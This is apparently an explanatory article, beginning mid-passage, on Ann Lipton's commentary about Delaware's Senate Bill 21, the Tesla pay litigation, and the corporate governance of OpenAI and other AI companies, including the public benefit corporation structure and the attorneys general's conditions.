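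Tornetta's lawyers included Lipton's old firm, Bernstein Litowitz, which she had left five years before the suit began.

### Delaware rewrites its rules

By the time the justices ruled, Delaware's legislature had replaced much of the law at issue. McCormick's decision had prompted Musk to campaign against the state, and Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas. Other companies had left or threatened to leave. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 on February 17, 2025, and Governor Matt Meyer signed it 36 days later. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law* attributes the speed largely to the legislature bypassing its normal process for amending the corporate statute.

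The main change is that one approval is now enough for most deals with a controlling shareholder. Wolter explains in *Senate Bill 21* that either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders can provide it. A buyout that takes a company private still needs both. The law also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence and narrows shareholders' right to inspect company documents.

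Under the law's new one-third minimum, Musk would not have been a controller of Tesla in 2018. That alone would not have saved his pay because, as Lipton had pointed out in "The Bill Comes Due," McCormick's findings about the directors and the vote would still leave him without a sound approval. But Tornetta would have had more trouble proving that the directors were not independent, and fewer documents to use as evidence.

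Lipton responded on the day the bill appeared with a post sarcastically titled "Delaware Decides Delaware Law Has No Value", as the legislature was about to override much of the case law that attracts companies to the state. She also worried about the Tesla appeal. In an ABC News story, summarised by Tulane University, about the role of Tesla's law firm in drafting the bill, she said that if the bill did not exclude pending cases, the court could take that as a signal to restore Musk's pay. The final law excludes cases pending on February 17, and one of its main drafters told senators that it would not affect Musk's case.

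A week after the post, Lipton wrote "RIP American shareholder capitalism" for FT Alphaville, a *Financial Times* blog. Senate Bill 21 leaves shareholders with fewer ways to restrain managers, so the title fits her worry in "The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy", which she was presenting to other scholars that month.

The bill's supporters mainly wanted to make the law more certain and keep companies in the state. Schwartz, Frawley and Weinberg (2025), in *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms*, say it gives directors, officers and shareholders "statutory clarity". Schwartz and Frawley also represented Tesla in the pay appeal. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Changes to Treatment of Conflicted Transactions* (2025), the governor's office said the bill would help Delaware remain "the premier home for U.S. and global businesses". The state also had money at stake,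 since it collects large sums in franchise taxes from companies incorporated there.

The supporters' best evidence may be the votes of Tesla's investors. They approved the pay plan twice, the second time after receiving a judge's account of its faults, and also voted to leave Delaware. If outside shareholders don't want the protection, it is hard to say whom the stricter rules were helping. Tesla is an odd company to generalise from, though. Lipton estimated that individuals held 40 to 50 percent of its stock, and many of them admired Musk.

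*Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) identifies a different consequence, which is that a large investor can now settle in advance whether it controls a company, for example by stopping at 33 percent of the votes. Judges used to decide this after the event. Supporters call the change certainty, but it also lets a dominant founder choose the weaker rules.

### The brief that cites the post

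Charles Elson, a retired professor of corporate governance at the University of Delaware, cited Lipton's post "Delaware Decides Delaware Law Has No Value" in a brief to the Delaware Supreme Court supporting Tornetta in the Tesla appeal (Elson, 2025, *Amicus Curiae Brief of Charles M. Elson in Support of Appellee*). He used it to support his claim that the bill rewrote much of the state's corporate law, including the law on most of the issues that Musk and his allies had raised. He argued that the justices therefore had little reason to change the old rules for a single case.

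Elson also argued that threats to leave Delaware were nothing new. In 1988 the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton lost a case there and told clients that perhaps it was time to "migrate out of Delaware". The state's Supreme Court later overruled the decision, but Elson saw no evidence that the threat was why. He thought companies valued Delaware because its judges were predictable, and gave Twitter as an example. Some commentators had feared that Musk would defy an order to buy it, but he completed the purchase without being ordered to.

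In the appeal, the venture capital firm Sequoia, which supported Musk, cited another of Ann Lipton's posts, from April 2024, when it complained that Delaware judges paid too much attention to directors' personal relationships. Elson quoted the same post in reply. In it, Lipton describes how the courts once treated directors as independent unless "blood or money" tied them to the person they were judging. One judge tried to widen the test to include professional and social ties. The Delaware Supreme Court resisted at first, but its later decisions gradually adopted his approach. Elson argued that McCormick had followed those later decisions. The justices did not settle the argument, because they decided the case on the remedy.

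### The constitutional challenge

Shareholders soon challenged the new law. Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy stockholder, sued over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's power to do justice between the parties and had eliminated claims shareholders already had.

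On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports. If a controlling shareholder's deal meets the new conditions, courts can no longer undo it or award damages against the shareholder, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). The ruling settles whether Delaware had the power to change its law, but the court had no reason to address Lipton's objection that Delaware shouldn't have changed it.

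### The Shareholder Primacy podcast

By June 2025 Lipton had also started a podcast, *Shareholder Primacy*, with Michael Levin, an activist investor in Chicago. Activist investors buy shares in a company and press its managers to change course, using the shareholder rights that Lipton studies. She described the podcast to the University of Colorado Law School as a "pet project" on current issues in corporate law and the rights and responsibilities of investors.

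## Commentary on OpenAI and other AI companies since November 2023

Politico quoted Lipton on November 27, 2023, in a story headlined "OpenAI and the future of the corporation", the earliest press appearance on her CV that concerns an AI company. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Since then Lipton has mostly commented on AI companies in short remarks to reporters, and the articles on her CV are about other subjects. But together the remarks form an argument about who decides whether such a company keeps a promise to serve the public.

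### How OpenAI's directors lost

Elon Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations did not cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose members set most of the rules by contract. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", as Fried and Reiter recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

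Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the LLC but, as Fortune (2023) reported, had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the business, partly because of tax law. A charity can go into business with private investors if people with no financial interest in the outcome have the final say. ProMarket explains that OpenAI's lawyers gave the independent directors control to meet this test.

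When the directors fired Altman on November 17, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also seem to have worried that he was selling products too quickly to be safe. One executive protested that the board's duty could not be to let the company die, and a director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. Only one of the directors who had fired Altman, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. The economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined him, according to MacLellan in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023).

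The directors had complete legal control but lost to their own staff and an investor without a vote. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way from its original commitments. Lipton also gave more weight to money than to legal form in her later remarks.

### Musk's threat to build AI outside Tesla

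On January 15, 2024, Musk posted that he would be "uncomfortable" making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build the products outside Tesla. He owned 13 percent at the time, having sold tens of billions of dollars of Tesla stock to pay for Twitter, and he had recently started xAI to compete with OpenAI.

Lipton objected that Musk, while Tesla's chief executive and a director, was turning down profitable work for Tesla and redirecting it "to his private companies". She said this suggested he was violating his fiduciary duties, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Musk's warning about Tesla stake raises governance questions* (2024).

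The rule behind her comment is the corporate opportunity doctrine, which stops directors and officers from taking business opportunities that belong to their company. Courts ask, among other things, whether the company could afford the opportunity and whether it fits the company's line of business. If someone offers Tesla's chief executive a robotics start-up that Tesla could use and pay for, he should take the offer to Tesla's board. If independent directors know all the facts and decline, he can usually buy the start-up himself.

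Musk had called Tesla an "AI/robotics company" for years, which made the "line of business" question easy. Charles Elson, the governance professor who later cited Lipton's blog in the Tesla pay appeal, told Reuters that Musk could not go ahead without the company's permission.

Even so, the post on its own was probably not a breach. An executive may ask for more votes and resign if he doesn't get them, and Tesla has no claim to every AI idea Musk has. A shareholder would need to identify a particular opportunity that he took. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Tesla's board about something more concrete, Musk's decision to put X (formerly Twitter) ahead of Tesla for scarce Nvidia chips, which he blamed on logistics.

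Musk's threat to take his AI work elsewhere also complicates the argument that Tesla's investors didn't want the protection Delaware law gave them. When Tesla asked them in 2024 to reapprove his cancelled pay plan, they had reason to fear that he would leave with that work if they refused. According to an article in ProMarket, such a vote could not be expected to reflect what shareholders really thought of the pay.

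### What a public benefit corporation has to do

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn the LLC into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control.

OpenAI's case for restructuring was mainly about money. It said that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined" and that investors wanted ordinary shares, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead*. Its latest investors had put in $6.6 billion on condition that it change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years. The cap also made it harder to offer employees stock like its competitors'. Two of those competitors, Anthropic and xAI, already used a structure similar to the one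 OpenAI proposed.

Lipton told Reuters that the only reason to choose a public benefit corporation (PBC) over another kind of corporation was "the declaration to the public". A PBC's directors have to weigh its mission but needn't put it first, and in practice the controlling shareholders decide how closely the company follows it. In May 2025 she told Sherwood News that enforcement was "unbelievably weak" (*Who's the real winner when OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation?*). In her view, OpenAI's behaviour would depend on whether it could attract investment, whatever form it chose.

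Delaware's statute largely supports her. In an unlisted company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests. They lose if the directors were informed and had no personal stake, unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors without a conflict of interest can usually avoid paying damages even if they lose. Members of the public, whom the company promises to benefit, cannot bring this claim.

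A hypothetical AI lab has a model ready for release. Its testers find that the model could help someone attack a power grid. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $1 billion in lost sales.

If the lab is an ordinary corporation, its directors can justify waiting on the grounds that an attack would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Judges seldom question that kind of reasoning. But the directors can't safely order a delay purely for the public's sake while admitting that it will leave shareholders worse off in the long run. Lipton's statement that ordinary directors must "always maximize wealth" describes their duty, but in practice they have more discretion than the phrase suggests.

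If the lab is a PBC, the directors can openly choose the public over the $1 billion. They can also release the model on time, as long as they have considered the danger. An investor with 2 percent could sue over either decision but would probably lose. The town that suffers the blackout couldn't sue over the balancing decision, although it might have another claim.

If a nonprofit controls the PBC, it can elect directors who care about the grid and replace them if they release the model too soon. But by default it can't order a delay itself, and new directors would have the same duty to balance profit and mission as the old ones. A determined nonprofit could still have a lot of influence, which fits Lipton's point that the controlling shareholder matters more than the PBC label.

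The weakness she describes helps directors who put safety first as much as those who put profit first. A PBC's investors would struggle to punish a board for an expensive delay. The law allows a board to be cautious but puts little pressure on it to be.

### Did the old LLC have stronger duties?

Sherwood News also quoted Lipton as saying that in an LLC "there are no fiduciary obligations of any kind" on the people who run it. She thought OpenAI probably wanted to become a PBC mostly so that it would be a corporation, with duties that investors recognise.

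This is too broad as a general statement. In Delaware, an LLC's managers owe fiduciary duties unless its agreement changes or removes them. Many agreements do remove them, which may be what she had in mind. OpenAI had instead redirected them. According to Foley (2024), when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that the arm's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance its Charter, a short statement of principles.

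A group of lawyers, a law professor and a former OpenAI employee emphasized this in a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2025), as the group calls itself, quoted the LLC agreement, under which the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit's directors managed the LLC directly, so the attorneys general, who oversee charities, could step in if the directors neglected the mission. An ordinary PBC would have a weaker duty, and the nonprofit and the attorneys general would have less power over it.

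Lipton's remark was close to the truth for investors, since nobody running the LLC had to protect returns. But the public had more legal protection under the LLC than the remark implies. She and the letter's signatories agree about the PBC itself. They call its duty to the public "toothless in practice" and say that no reported case had enforced it in more than a decade.

### The bid, the retreat and the October 2025 conditions

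Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2024, accusing them of breaking contractual promises by putting profit ahead of the public good. OpenAI replied that Musk had backed a for-profit structure and left after failing to get majority ownership and full control. The suit was still under way in early May 2026, according to Fried and Reiter.

On February 10, 2025, a group led by Musk offered about $100 billion for control of OpenAI, and the *Financial Times* quoted Lipton in its story that day. The bid was awkward for OpenAI because a charity that gives up a valuable asset is supposed to get a fair price, and a rival had now named one. A week later, the newspaper reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off a hostile buyer. A PBC's directors also have some protection, since they can weigh a bid's effect on the public as well as its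 price.

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. According to Fortune (2025), this only hid the conflict between mission and profit until the next crisis. The attorneys general allowed the conversion in October, after obtaining the 20 concessions listed in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

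The most important one requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A Foundation director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board must chair the committee. If the invented lab had these rules, its directors could not consider the $1 billion, and the committee could order the delay itself.

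The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors. Other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. The attorneys general also get regular meetings with senior executives and advance notice of any deal that would reduce the Foundation's rights.

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but criticised several parts of it. The mission comes first only on safety and security issues, which don't clearly include lobbying. The profit cap is gone, and all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, where directors have to consider investors' interests on most subjects. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and will receive more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make its directors less willing to slow the company down.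 In a paper whose abstract LexBlog posted, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that the structure creates "real friction" but in the wrong places.

These conditions make OpenAI's promise more enforceable than Lipton's remarks suggest, but they don't show that she was wrong about PBCs. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and the rules they obtained go well beyond the PBC statute. Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official has the same leverage over it.

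In a podcast interview with Matteo Gatti of Rutgers, ECGI's *Corporate Governing and the Role of Shareholder Primacy with Ann Lipton*, Lipton argues more broadly that Delaware's insistence on putting shareholders first is a warning that corporate governance can't be trusted to control companies on society's behalf, and that regulators have to do it. The two attorneys general did some of this regulating at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether their busy offices will continue.

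### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's also had directors whose job was to protect a social mission, and Lipton had been commenting since July 2022 on the ice cream maker's fight with its owner, Unilever. The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg quoted her on it, as did NPR in September 2025, when the co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned. In May 2026, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard compared the dispute with the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thanked Lipton among others for comments on their draft.

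When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. The independent directors oversaw the social mission and the brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. This arrangement worked for about twenty years, at least in public. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, to stop sales in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest. Unilever then gave the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

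Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company and Altman returned stronger, while some of the most safety-minded researchers later left. Most critics of these structures worry that mission directors will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter think the directors may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well.

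Anthropic is less exposed to this risk. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects four of the company's seven directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic has disclosed that the required majority grows over time, but not how large it must be. The switch protects investors from a reckless board, but it also limits how far the trustees can defy investors.

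The evidence for "double trouble" is thin, since it comes from only two companies, and the researchers who left OpenAI might have left anyway. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The authors doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the board's actions of 2023 soon, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor.

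That last point is close to Lipton's expectation that investors' money will decide what a company does. Fried and Reiter show what can happen when directors try to resist it. Anthropic is a more recent example. It had previously paused work on models that it might class as dangerous, but in February 2026, without shareholders having to sue or use the kill switch, it said it would stop doing so if a competitor released one that was as good or better.

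### Selling shares to the public

Lipton and her podcast co-host, Michael Levin, discussed SpaceX's planned share sale in *SpaceX IPO*, an episode from May 27, 2026. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, so its investors would also be buying into an AI company. OpenAI also aims to go public.

A stock exchange listing would make it much easier to sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so the 2 percent needed to sue would have cost about $10 billion. Once a public benefit corporation's shares trade on a national exchange, Delaware lets anyone with $2 million of its stock sue. The shareholder would still have to meet the same difficult test, and the directors would probably still pay nothing if the shareholder won.
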